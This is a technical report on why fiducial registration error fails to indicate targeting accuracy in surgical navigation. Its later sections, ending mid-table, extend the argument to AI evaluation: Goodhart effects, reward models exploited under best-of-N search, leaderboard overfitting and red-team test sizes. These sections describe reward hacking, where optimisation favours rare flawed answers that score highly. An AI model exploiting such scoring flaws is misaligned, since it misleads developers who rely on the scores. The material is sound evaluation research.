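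A commercial system's accuracy estimate did no better in Mongen and Willems's *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*. They placed one extra marker on the scalp near the planned entry point, left it out of the registration and used it as the target. In seven patients, the operating team used a Medtronic system, whose displayed accuracy estimate accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in TRE (R² = 0.04, p = 0.67).

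Seven patients are far too few to show that the estimate is worthless. If the relation was positive, an R² of 0.04 means a correlation of 0.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.65 to 0.83. Mongen and Willems chose the number of patients to compare markers with surface matching, and it was enough for that (average errors were 2.49 and 5.35 mm respectively). They also warn that skin moves, that markers have width, and that accuracy at one point on the scalp may differ from accuracy deeper in the head.

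The main counter-evidence comes from *Fiducial versus nonfiducial neuronavigation registration assessment and considerations of accuracy* (2008). That team registered 30 volunteers with another Medtronic system in three ways, and measured the error at four markers on a rigid frame. It found a linear relationship between the displayed and the measured error for all three methods:

| Registration method | Displayed error (mm) | Measured error (mm) |
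| --- | --- | --- |
| Landmarks plus surface matching | 0.96 | 3.33 |
| Adhesive markers | 1.14 | 3.49 |
| Anatomical landmarks | 2.3 | 3.96 |

On average, the displayed error ranked the three methods correctly, but it was far too low for all of them. Anyone who took the displayed 1.14 mm as the navigation accuracy would have underestimated the error by a factor of three.

In most of these studies, the target was a marker or landmark. Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues, in *Target and trajectory clinical application accuracy in neuronavigation* (2011), came closer to what a surgeon cares about by measuring where a catheter had ended up in the brains of 15 consecutive patients. The error at the catheter's tip differed by an average of 4.9 mm (standard deviation 4.8 mm) from the error the navigation system had reported. A catheter can also miss for reasons unrelated to registration, such as bending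 during insertion or the brain shifting. Those errors matter to the patient too, but they mean that not all of the difference can be attributed to FRE.

### Two published tables, recalculated

Two papers from the Netherlands Cancer Institute list FRE and TRE for every patient but do not report the correlation between them. The correlations below were calculated for this report from those lists.

*Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking* reports 13 successful registrations. In *Electromagnetic surgical navigation in patients undergoing mandibular surgery*, Brouwer de Koning, Geldof and colleagues (2021) studied 11 patients who were having part of the lower jaw removed. They registered with four screws and measured TRE both at anatomical landmarks, such as the tips of teeth, and at the ends of the slots in a printed cutting guide, which show the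 surgeon where to saw.

| Target | Patients | Correlation of FRE and TRE | 95% interval | Range if any one patient is left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver tumour | 13 | 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.76 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| Jaw, anatomical landmarks | 11 | 0.61 | 0.01 to 0.89 | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Jaw, cutting guide | 11 | 0.24 | −0.42 to 0.74 | 0.10 to 0.47 |

The last column shows how unstable these figures are. In the liver series, one patient had the second-worst FRE, 11.4 mm, but the best TRE, 1.0 mm. Excluding that patient gives a correlation of 0.62. Another patient had by far the best FRE, 2.5 mm, and a TRE of 1.8 mm. Excluding only that patient gives a correlation of 0.16. The patient with the worst FRE, 12.2 mm, had a TRE of 10.3 mm. A surgeon who saw FREs of 11.4 mm and 12.2 mm would have had no reason to expect a tenfold difference in error at the tumour.

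(The summary row of the liver table appears to have its columns swapped. It gives 6.3 mm under FRE and 8.1 mm under TRE, whereas the individual rows and the text give the reverse. The standard deviation of FRE also comes to 2.5 mm, not the printed 1.4 mm.)

In the jaw series, seven of the 11 patients had an FRE below 1 mm, which Brouwer de Koning and colleagues took as a sign of very high accuracy. In those seven patients, the error at the cutting guide ranged from 1.2 to 5.8 mm. The two largest cutting-guide errors in the series, 5.8 and 4.8 mm, occurred in patients with FREs of 0.8 and 0.7 mm. The patient with the 4.8 mm error also had the largest error at the anatomical landmarks, 4.9 mm. The paper cites 1.5 mm as a clinically acceptable error.

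The highest FRE in the series, 4.1 mm, did reflect a real fault, a tracking sensor that was loose in its housing. The target errors in that patient were 4.6 and 3.7 mm. Leaving that patient out lowers the correlation to 0.55 for the anatomical landmarks and 0.10 for the cutting guide.

### Why the correlations are low but not always zero

Theory predicts a small positive correlation if the size of the marker errors varies moderately from patient to patient, and most of these results fit that prediction. In 2009, Shamir and colleagues found that, "contrary to common belief", typical errors ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 mm on the scan and from 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patient. Errors that all the markers share bring the correlation closer to zero.

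Surgical teams also discard some registrations before anyone analyses the data. Brouwer de Koning and colleagues advised repeating any registration with a large FRE, and the team often did so. Paraskevopoulos and colleagues used a 2.5 mm limit. The remaining registrations have fairly similar FREs, which makes a strong correlation with any other measure unlikely. Without this filtering, FRE might look more useful, mainly because it would catch more gross mistakes.

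The clinical samples are too small to distinguish a weak correlation from none. With 13 patients, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to reach statistical significance, and with seven patients, about 0.75. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 patients, far more than any of these clinical studies included. A finding of "no correlation" in one of them is therefore compatible with a modest correlation.

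The 612 scenarios from 2009 do not solve this problem because they come from 12 patients, an average of 51 each, so the same landmarks recur with the same errors. The method may even lower the correlation between TRE and FRE. If the surgeon located one landmark badly, TRE is large when that landmark is the target, but FRE is low because the remaining landmarks fit well. When the same landmark is used as a marker, FRE is high, but the target is another landmark, whose error is usually smaller. Within one patient, a high TRE therefore tends to go with a low FRE because of how the team divided up the landmarks.

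*Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* points out that TRE can be measured directly only at a known marker or landmark. The measurement therefore includes the error in localizing that point. In the 2009 study, the localization errors on the scan and on the patient together come to between 1.7 and 3.6 mm for a single landmark. The average "target error" was 4.1 mm, so a good part of it may have come from localizing the target rather than from the registration.

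If this additional error is pure noise, it partly hides any relation between FRE and the measured error, but it can also create one. If all of a patient's landmarks are hard to locate, including the one used as the target, FRE and the measured error tend to be high together, even where the registration is good. Perwög and colleagues found a medium correlation between TRE and the error in locating targets, although the usual formula for combining the two assumes there is none. Shared difficulty in locating landmarks might explain why FRE was more closely related to the error at the jaw's anatomical landmarks, which are harder to pinpoint, than to the error at the cutting guide, but with 11 patients the difference might also be chance.

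### When the fit is between two images

Many registrations align whole images without markers and allow one image to stretch and bend. Researchers use this "nonrigid" registration to compare different people's brains, for example. They rarely know where each point should go, so they commonly judge the result by how similar the two images look afterwards, or by tissue overlap, which measures how much regions with the same label, such as grey matter, coincide.

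In 2012 Torsten Rohlfing wrote a "registration" algorithm to show that a method can do extremely well on image similarity and tissue overlap while putting the anatomy in the wrong place. Its transformations were highly inaccurate, but these measures, even in combination, did not distinguish its results from accurate ones.

An algorithm that simply rearranges pixels is the easiest example of how this can happen. Given two brain scans, it can move bright pixels from anywhere in the first to wherever the second is bright, and dark pixels to wherever the second is dark. The rearranged scan will look very much like the second one, even though a pixel from the left side of the brain may have ended up on the right. If the tissue labels depend mainly on brightness, they will largely match too.

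Of the criteria Rohlfing tested, only the overlap of small, localized anatomical regions reliably separated reasonable registrations from inaccurate ones. A small structure works almost like a landmark, because it can overlap with its counterpart only if the registration has put it in roughly the right place. A region that extends through much of the brain can overlap well even if most of its points are misaligned.

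His algorithm is deliberately extreme. It proves that a high similarity score is not sufficient evidence of accuracy, but ordinary algorithms have to keep neighbouring points together, which rules out the crudest ways of getting a high score. Their similarity scores might still give some information about accuracy, as FRE does when the size of the marker errors varies.

However, the problem did occur in a published method. Two researchers had proposed a new registration algorithm in a leading computer science journal and judged it by image similarity alone. Rohlfing and Avants (2012) obtained data from them and reported in *"Nonparametric Local Smoothing" is not image registration* that the algorithm made the images similar but did not produce accurate transformations. A simple rearrangement of pixels consistently achieved greater similarity than the algorithm.

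Some later researchers adopted Rohlfing's remedy. *Registration of 3D fetal neurosonography and MRI* (2013) describes aligning ultrasound and MRI scans of fetal brains, in which shadows and blurring make precise landmarks hard to find. The team outlined four small regions by hand and measured their overlap.

The field still has no standard measure of accuracy. *Solving the where problem and quantifying geometric variation in neuroanatomy* (2025) calls this an important open question and explains that image similarity alone cannot settle it. Sliding points along a band of equal brightness leaves the image unchanged, so infinitely many transformations fit it equally well.

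## What the displayed number is good for, and what can replace it

A surgeon who sees an unusually high FRE has good reason to stop and look for the cause. Fitzpatrick compares FRE to a sentinel. A very large value suggests that a marker has moved or the system is broken, as with the jaw patient whose tracking sensor was loose. An unusually small value, like a normal one, indicates only that the system appears to be working.

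The marker layout affects how large a fault must be to raise FRE noticeably. Take the 100 mm square of four markers again, with an FLE of 2 mm and the target 100 mm below. Suppose the surgeon repeats any registration with an FRE above 2.4 mm, a limit that about one in 100 sound registrations exceeds. If the operator records two neighbouring markers in the wrong order, FRE rises to about 71 mm, far above the limit.

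Smaller faults often go unnoticed. If the scalp swells under one marker and lifts it by 4 mm, the fit tilts to follow it and the typical target error rises from 1.9 to 3.6 mm, yet FRE exceeds the limit only about one time in 14. If the marker lifts by 10 mm, FRE exceeds the limit about four times in five, but by then the typical target error is 7.7 mm.

Even a serious mistake can leave FRE unchanged if the marker layout is symmetrical. If the operator swaps two diagonally opposite markers of the square, the computer can flip the square about the other diagonal and fit all four markers as well as before. The scan is then upside down, and the target appears 200 mm from its true position. The surgeon would notice this at once, but the FRE would be the same. An irregular layout avoids the problem.

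The other established use of FRE is to estimate a system's FLE from many registrations. With four markers, an estimate from a single registration can easily be off by half. Averaging the squared FRE over 20 registrations reduces the margin to about 13 per cent, and averaging over 100 reduces it to about 6 per cent. Averaging does not help with errors that all the markers share.

### Following one patient over time

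Before each session of radiotherapy for prostate cancer, staff can locate markers implanted in the gland and use them to aim the beam, so they register the same patient many times. In *Fiducial registration error as a statistical process control metric in image-guidance radiotherapy*, Ung and Wee (2011) plotted each patient's FRE on a control chart, a tool factories use to detect when a machine drifts. They calculated the chart's limits from that patient's first few values. The number of alarms hardly depended on how many early values they used, as long as they used at least five.

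Charts for 15 of the 34 patients went outside their limits. In five of these, uncorrected rotation contributed to the residual error. Ung's thesis, *Uncertainties in prostate targeting during radiotherapy* (2012), also linked some changes to shrinkage of the prostate during treatment. Marker fit is well suited to detecting shrinkage, because shrinkage changes the distances between markers, which rigid movement cannot do. If the gland shrinks by 5 per cent, a marker 20 mm from the centre is left with a misfit of about 1 mm.

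Comparing a patient's FRE across sessions removes much of what makes FRE hard to interpret, since the markers and their number stay the same. However, a constant error present from the first session would not trigger an alarm. The study was also retrospective, so it cannot show that acting on the alarms would have improved treatment.

### Checking a point outside the fit

The most direct replacement for FRE is to leave some markers out of the fit and treat them as targets. *A phantom study to evaluate three different registration platform* did this with a separate group of markers to compare ways of aligning scans for radiotherapy. Averaged over many registrations, the squared distance at a held-out marker equals the squared TRE there plus the squared error in locating the marker. An engineer who knows the average squared locating error can subtract it to get the average squared TRE.

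For a single patient, a held-out marker is a poor guide to the error at a deep target. Suppose the team puts a fifth marker in the middle of the square and locates it no more precisely than the others. Its typical discrepancy is 2.2 mm, but most of that is the error in locating the marker. The marker is also close to the horizontal axes of rotation, so a tilt that moves the target hardly moves the marker. The correlation between the discrepancy and the error at the target is only about 0.05. A precisely located marker right beside the target would be far better, but the team would have to get it there. If the markers are adhesive, the held-out one may also slide with the skin along with the rest.

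An experienced user of 3D Slicer, a free medical imaging program, describes the same difficulty in the program's forum thread *RMSE in Landmarks Registration*. Measuring the error properly requires a reference about ten times more accurate than the error itself. Landmarks that an expert picks by hand take a lot of work and are usually less accurate than the registration they are supposed to check.

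Medtronic instructs surgeons to touch several bony landmarks frequently while navigating, and to register again if accuracy has degraded. Surgeons can also record checkpoints beforehand. If the reference frame moves after surgery begins and they have no checkpoints, they have to register again or abandon the system.

These checks can reveal faults that arise after the computer has calculated FRE. In a safety notice, Brainlab (2013) warned that small inaccuracies could grow when the reference frame was far from the operating site or the camera moved a lot during the procedure. In the worst case, the display would show the instrument in the wrong place, and Brainlab relied on users' own accuracy checks as the safeguard.

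The surgeon makes that check by eye, and only at points within reach. Medtronic's criterion for going ahead is whether the surgeon is "satisfied with the registration accuracy". A rotation error of two degrees about an axis through the tip of the nose leaves the tip aligned but can move a point 10 cm behind it by 3.5 mm. Checking landmarks near the operating site, on different sides of it, is therefore more useful than checking a convenient one on the face.

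### Predicting the error from the layout

The TRE formula gives the typical error at any point, including points nobody can touch, but it needs a value for FLE. Perwög and colleagues tested it with two FLE values, one from repeated measurements of the markers and one from the FRE of the registration at hand. The table gives average errors in millimetres. The last column gives the share of targets where a statistical test found no significant difference between the measured error and the error predicted from measured FLE.

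| Subject | Measured error | Predicted from measured FLE | Predicted from FRE | Targets matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic skull | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 56.8% |
| Anatomical specimen | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 72.5% |
| Volunteer | 2.30 | 1.86 | 4.52 | 45% |

The averages are more informative than the matches, since a test on ten or fewer repetitions can easily miss a real difference. Predictions from measured fiducial localization error (FLE) were within about a fifth of the measured averages. They were too low for the skull and the volunteer, and underestimating error is more dangerous than overestimating it. Part of the shortfall comes from error in locating the targets. Allowing for this error raised the three predictions to 1.30, 1.40 and 3.40 mm, all above the measured averages.

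For the volunteer, using FRE instead of measured FLE more than doubled the predicted error, to almost twice the measured error. But a surgical team has FRE, not measured FLE. Perwög and colleagues could measure FLE because their system gave them all the data. They say FLE is difficult to estimate on a patient, where it depends on the surgeon's experience and on how easy each marker is to reach.

The same research group had been more pessimistic about an earlier experiment of the same design. *Exploring the clinical validity of predicted TRE in navigation* (Bickel, Güler and colleagues, 2010) found no strong correlation between predictions and measurements, called the predictions "too optimistic" and advised caution during surgery. The two analyses are compatible, because a formula can roughly predict the typical size of the error without identifying the registrations that went wrong.

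The formula can also rank locations by likely error. *Novel microscope-based visual display and nasopharyngeal registration for auditory brainstem implantation* lists predicted and measured errors for six targets around the ears of an anatomical specimen. The predicted error was at least as large as the measured error at all six, and their correlation was 0.92. Six targets are very few, but comparing locations is the use that suits the formula best. A team can make this comparison before the operation, while there is still time to move the markers.

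*Visual display for surgical targeting* (Regodić, Bárdosi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to show surgeons the predicted error as they work. The display, which can appear in the eyepieces of a surgical microscope, draws one ellipse around the instrument tip and another around the target. Each ellipse is meant to show the region, in the plane across the instrument, that contains the true position with 95 per cent probability.

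Fourteen people found hidden targets in Lego models more accurately and quickly with the display than with ordinary cross-sections alone. The display also had symbols for direction and depth, so the ellipses may have contributed little to this result. The team checked registration by eye and did not measure TRE, so the experiment does not show whether the ellipses were the right size. If the real FLE were twice the assumed one, a 95 per cent ellipse would contain the true position only about 53 per cent of the time. It is also unclear how surgeons would act on such a display, since the 2021 game that compared error figures had only five players.

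### A jaw system that reports error at the target

*Electromagnetic Navigation in Mandibular Reconstruction Using Autologous Grafts* (2026) describes a system from Heidelberg for rebuilding the lower jaw with pieces of the patient's fibula. After registration, the software reports FRE and a "target registration error" at two planned positions, the condyle (the end of the jaw that forms the joint) and the centre of the graft. A surgeon who considers these values too high can repeat the registration.

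Two surgeons tried it in 11 operations on 3D-printed skulls. Registering the graft took up to nine attempts. The team set no fixed limit for acceptable error because cases differed. In one case FRE was 4.0 mm, but the surgeon accepted the registration because the reported target errors, 2.1 and 1.4 mm, looked reasonable. A later scan showed the condyle 4.0 mm from its planned position.

The reported target errors are calculated, probably using FRE. In the 11 registrations of the jaw itself, the reported error at the condyle was always 0.72 to 0.82 times FRE. The paper gives no formula, but this narrow range is what one would expect if the software multiplies FRE by a factor that depends on the layout.

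If the displayed number is the fiducial registration error (FRE), repeating the registration until the number falls selects for a low FRE. When the errors are random, the best-fitting of nine attempts is on average no more accurate at the target than the first. Averaging all nine would cut the random error in touching the landmarks to a third. Repeating the registration is still sensible when a high FRE alerts the user to an obvious slip, which is how FRE is ordinarily used.

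Across the 11 operations, the reported error at the condyle after graft registration averaged 1.1 mm, but the condyle ended up an average of 3.0 mm from the plan. The correlation between the two was almost exactly zero. The final deviation also includes any error in how the surgeon positioned the graft and any movement as it was fixed in place. With so few cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6.

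### How much error the task allows

Even a perfectly measured TRE would not be enough to tell whether the patient was at risk. Suppose TRE is typically 3 mm, equally likely in any direction, and the surgeon aims a biopsy needle at the centre of a tumour. The needle will miss a tumour 6 mm across about 22 per cent of the time, but almost never miss one 20 mm across. If the surgeon is instead outlining a 60 mm opening in the skull, the same error shifts its edge by 3 mm, which often will not matter.

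Regulatory documents leave this judgement to the user. A US clearance record for a cranial navigation system, reproduced by Innolitics, lists biopsies, electrode placement for deep brain stimulation and skull openings under a single indication. It refers users to the manual's accuracy section so they can decide whether the system suits their needs.

In *Framing image registration as a landmark detection problem for label-noise-aware task representation*, Waldmannstetter, Ezhov and colleagues (2023) propose scoring algorithms by "hit rate", the share of landmarks placed within a chosen tolerance of the reference position. The clinicians they interviewed cared more about landmarks that were badly off than about small differences in position.

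Suppose one algorithm is off by 3 mm at each of ten landmarks, while another is off by 1 mm at nine and by 15 mm at the tenth. The second has the better average error, 2.4 mm. With a tolerance of 5 mm, the first aligns all ten landmarks acceptably and the second aligns nine. With a tolerance of 2 mm, the first aligns none and the second still aligns nine. Waldmannstetter and colleagues found such reversals among 15 algorithms that aligned brain scans from before and after tumour surgery, using 739 pairs of landmarks. Some algorithms did much better once the tolerance increased. They argue that planning a biopsy would call for a small tolerance, while checking whether a tumour has grown allows a larger one.

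They report a correlation of −0.49 between hits and TRE as evidence that the hit rate measures something different. But a hit is a TRE below the chosen distance, so the moderate correlation mainly reflects the detail that the threshold discards. Whether that detail matters depends on whether the chosen distance is the right one.

Their default method sets the distance by how much human annotators disagree. Most repeat annotations fell within about 5 mm of the originals, though a few were almost 24 mm away. Disagreement indicates how finely the data can distinguish algorithms, not how much error a patient can tolerate. They suspect that annotations are noisier near the tumour, so a distance set locally by disagreement would be largest where accuracy may matter most. A fixed limit based on the operation avoids this, but someone with clinical knowledge has to set it. The score also needs reference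 landmarks, so it is more useful for choosing an algorithm than for deciding whether to trust the registration in a particular operation.

### Why the number stayed on the screen

In 2009 Fitzpatrick concluded that surgeons should stop using measures of marker fit to judge registration quality for the patients they were about to operate on, but manufacturers kept displaying them. The recorded explanations, mostly from teachers, reviewers and users, are that the measures are convenient and that surgeons lack an alternative. University College London's *Fiducial Registration Tutorial* says that commercial systems often use FRE because it is easy to measure, and warns that using it as a measure of accuracy can be dangerous. Taleb and colleagues also warn that FRE may mislead the surgeon, who has no other indicator during registration.

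One user on the 3D Slicer forum wanted to find the fewest landmarks that would give a good alignment, and noticed that the root-mean-square error rose with each added landmark while the images appeared to line up better. Another noticed the same thing, asked how to measure the visible improvement, and was told that no general solution exists.

FRE also remains useful despite the proof. *Automated fiducial marker detection and localization in volumetric computed tomography images* (Regodić, Bardosi and Freysinger, 2021) repeats Fitzpatrick's distinction that FRE can indicate whether registration is working but should not serve as a measure of accuracy. That is a reason to keep an alarm on the screen, though a warning light would serve this purpose without giving the surgeon a number to mistake for the distance to the target.

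## Mathematical results on AI systems that score well and fail in use

Fitzpatrick's independence proof depends on a least-squares fit with normally distributed noise. Benchmark scores and refusal rates are not residuals of such a fit, so the proof does not apply to them, and it does not show that any AI metric is uncorrelated with harm.

AI evaluations can be checked for the same problems that affect FRE in surgery. The errors that matter may occur far from the tested cases, all the test items may share one error, or developers may have fitted the system to the kind of data that produces the score. A metric with one of these problems may still be informative, but that requires evidence.

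Fitting a system to the test can raise its score without improving it elsewhere. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment with three versions of one model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena. On 500 test prompts taken from the Arena, the version with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5 per cent of the time, and the version with 70 per cent Arena data beat it 49.9 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, these two versions scored 66.5 and 65.9 per cent respectively. The improvement may be real for the requests Arena users make, but it would mislead a company whose customers ask for other things.

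A shared error can do damage even when the metric correlates well with the truth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this drift for every version. The correlation between the measure and the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the best score had a true value of 986, while the best version available had a true value of 56,539. (In their formula, one near-perfect recommendation can outweigh all the others, so this is an extreme case, and they do not offer it as evidence about real systems.)

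### Reward models that are accurate on average

The remaining condition, a target far from the tested points, is a particular problem for reward models. Developers can easily check a reward model on a language model's typical answers, but they then use it to search for the best answers, which are not typical.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed a simple search called best-of-N. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Write r* for the true quality of an answer, which the developer does not know, and r̂ for the reward model's score. The reward model's error is the average squared difference between the two, over the answers that the language model ordinarily writes:

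ε² = mean of (r̂ − r*)²

Regret is the average true quality the user loses compared with some better way of answering. Huang and colleagues proved that a low ε does not guarantee low regret. For any ε up to a quarter and any N above a small minimum, there is a case in which regret is at least about ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the language model is right 20 per cent of the time. The reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in 1,000, which is wrong but has some feature that makes the reward model give it a 2. The mean squared error is 0.004, and a check of 300 typical answers would miss the flaw about three times in four.

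| Answers drawn (N) | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 25 | 1.02 | 97% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.7% |

At first, drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct. After that, it mainly makes it more likely that one has the flawed feature, and that answer always scores highest. The score rises with each row of the table.

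Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to N and the typical error by up to √N, which explains the √N in the theorem. With 100 answers in the example, the mean squared error on the chosen answers is 0.38, or 95 times the figure for typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in a small language model, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers.

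The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how common such reward models are. But Huang and colleagues proved that no method of choosing answers can remove the problem altogether. For every method, there is a case where the regret is at least ¼ε√C, where C measures how rarely the language model writes the answers that the better policy would give. If the better policy always gives an answer that the language model writes one time in 100, C is 100. With an ε of 0.05, the regret can then be 0.125 or more.

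A reward model can also fit its training data well and still rank a bad answer first. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example with four possible answers, whose true values are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first answer with the second hundreds of times, but the second with the third only once. Because human choices are noisy, the second answer wins that single comparison about 27 per cent of the time, although it is much worse. The best-fitting reward model then gives a positive value to a feature that the first two answers share, and can rank one of them at the top. When this happens, the top-ranked answer is at least one point worse than the best one. It happens at least 13 per cent of the time even with more than 500 comparisons, and comparing the first two answers another thousand times would not help.

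### When a good reward model does guarantee good answers

The guarantee holds again if the reward model is accurate on every answer, not just on average. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of training from existing models, notes that if two rewards never differ by more than ε, the average value of any policy differs by at most ε between them. The policy with the best score is then at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the score can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. However, no sample of answers can establish that the reward model is accurate everywhere. *PoEM* gives the example of a rare exploit that is missing from the answers used for checking but dominates the error after training.

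A weaker guarantee holds if the average error is small and the search is limited. In the table above, a developer who stopped at 25 answers would do very well. Huang and colleagues found that, with the best choice of N, the regret is at most of the order of ε to the power of two-thirds for a given C. But the best N depends on quantities the developer does not know, and can differ between prompts.

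They also designed a method that limits how far the search can favour rare answers. Its regret is at most of order ε√C, which matches the lower bound for any method, and this guarantee does not weaken as N grows. The method still has a setting whose ideal value depends on ε and C. Yu and colleagues used a more practical method, which subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that was unusual for the reward model. This raised accuracy with 512 answers from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent.

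Both methods are forms of what researchers call pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an option few people have tried can look best by chance. It is therefore safer to choose the option whose value is highest at the low end of its margin of error. However, a pessimistic rule will sometimes pass over an unusual answer that is better.

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). The paper also proved that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one when developers use it to train a language model. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show how well a reward model will work, because that also depends on how developers use it.

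### Choosing the highest score

The surgical proof concerns judging the error of one registration, whereas AI developers often compare many candidates and keep the one with the best score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns usually break down once people rely on them to control an outcome. This idea, now known as Goodhart's law, has several mechanisms. The simplest can occur without cheating, even when the test's only flaw is ordinary imprecision.

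Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose also that proxy scores and true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.2. The chosen model's proxy score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). By regression, its expected true quality is 0.2 times 2.5, or 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the best candidate's would be about 2.5 above. The chosen model is worse than the average candidate about three times in ten.

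With 10,000 candidates, the winning score rises to about 3.9, but the winner's expected quality rises only to 0.8. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, calls this mechanism "regressional" Goodhart and distinguishes it from "extremal" Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches cases where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as before. The flawed reward model above is an example of the extremal kind.

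In the regressional case, selection still helps, but less than the score suggests. It also weakens the correlation between score and quality among the selected candidates. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation within the top 1 per cent of scores is only 0.38. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this "benign" because the expected quality of the selected candidates keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even as the correlation among them falls towards zero. A weak correlation among the leading models is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark has stopped working, since it may still separate those models from the rest.

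The winning model's score also tends to be higher than it would be on new tasks of the same kind, because the winner was probably lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2 per cent, and about 0.9 points of that was luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

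To check their correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points across 14 benchmarks. The effect of luck on the winner's score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would roughly halve it. More tasks would not reduce an error that all the tasks share, such as one caused by a faulty grading rule.

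A developer can also improve its chance of a lucky score by entering more than once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which Chatbot Arena rated two identical copies of a model at 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them.

### Errors with heavy tails

The worked example with 100 candidates assumes that errors follow a normal curve, where extreme values are very rare. A heavy-tailed error is occasionally enormous. (Formally, the chance of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.)

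Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, expected quality is half the score, so a candidate that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, expected quality is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.04 at a score of 100. A very high score is then nearly always the result of error, because an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 times and a quality of 10 practically never occurs.

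*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, stricter selection eventually brings expected quality back to the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection raises expected quality without limit.

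Developers often try to keep training safe by penalising a model for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each answer is under the original and trained models. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the scores have heavy tails. Suppose an answer from the original model scores above x with probability 1/x³, and training raises the frequency of answers that score above a million to one in 100,000. The average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. The other 99,999 answers are unchanged, so users gain nothing from the higher average.

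Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found that the scores mostly resembled a normal curve, which has light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. Capping the score rules out heavy tails, but it would not have helped the developer in the best-of-N example, where no answer scored above 2.

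When errors do depend on quality, high-scoring candidates can be worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the poorest candidates tend to have the largest errors. Quality in this case averages 1 and cannot fall below 0. In one version of their formula, candidates that score above 10 have an expected quality of about 0.14, and those that score above 20 have an expected quality of about 0.003.

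A validation study that reports only a correlation therefore cannot show how strictly it is safe to select, because that also depends on the shape of the errors. With normal errors, stricter selection keeps helping at any positive correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also studied a case in which quality has a fixed maximum and the errors follow a power law, as in the 1/x³ example. Their rough limit for that case is to select no more strictly than the top 14 per cent when the correlation is 0.99, and about the top half when it is 0.9.

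### Failures too rare for the test

A test can also miss a failure because it is too small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that an operation can still carry risk even if it has caused no complications so far. If none has occurred in n patients, the upper 95 per cent limit on the complication rate is about 3/n.

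If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A system that passes all of 1,000 tests could therefore still fail 0.3 per cent of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses, though this is an upper limit and the true rate might be zero.

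*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to sets of harmful prompts that researchers use to test AI models. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, AdvBench has 520, and the largest set in the review has 2,100. The table also includes a test of 1,000 prompts for comparison.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance of passing all tests with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
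| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 313 | 0.95% | 9,500 | 73% |
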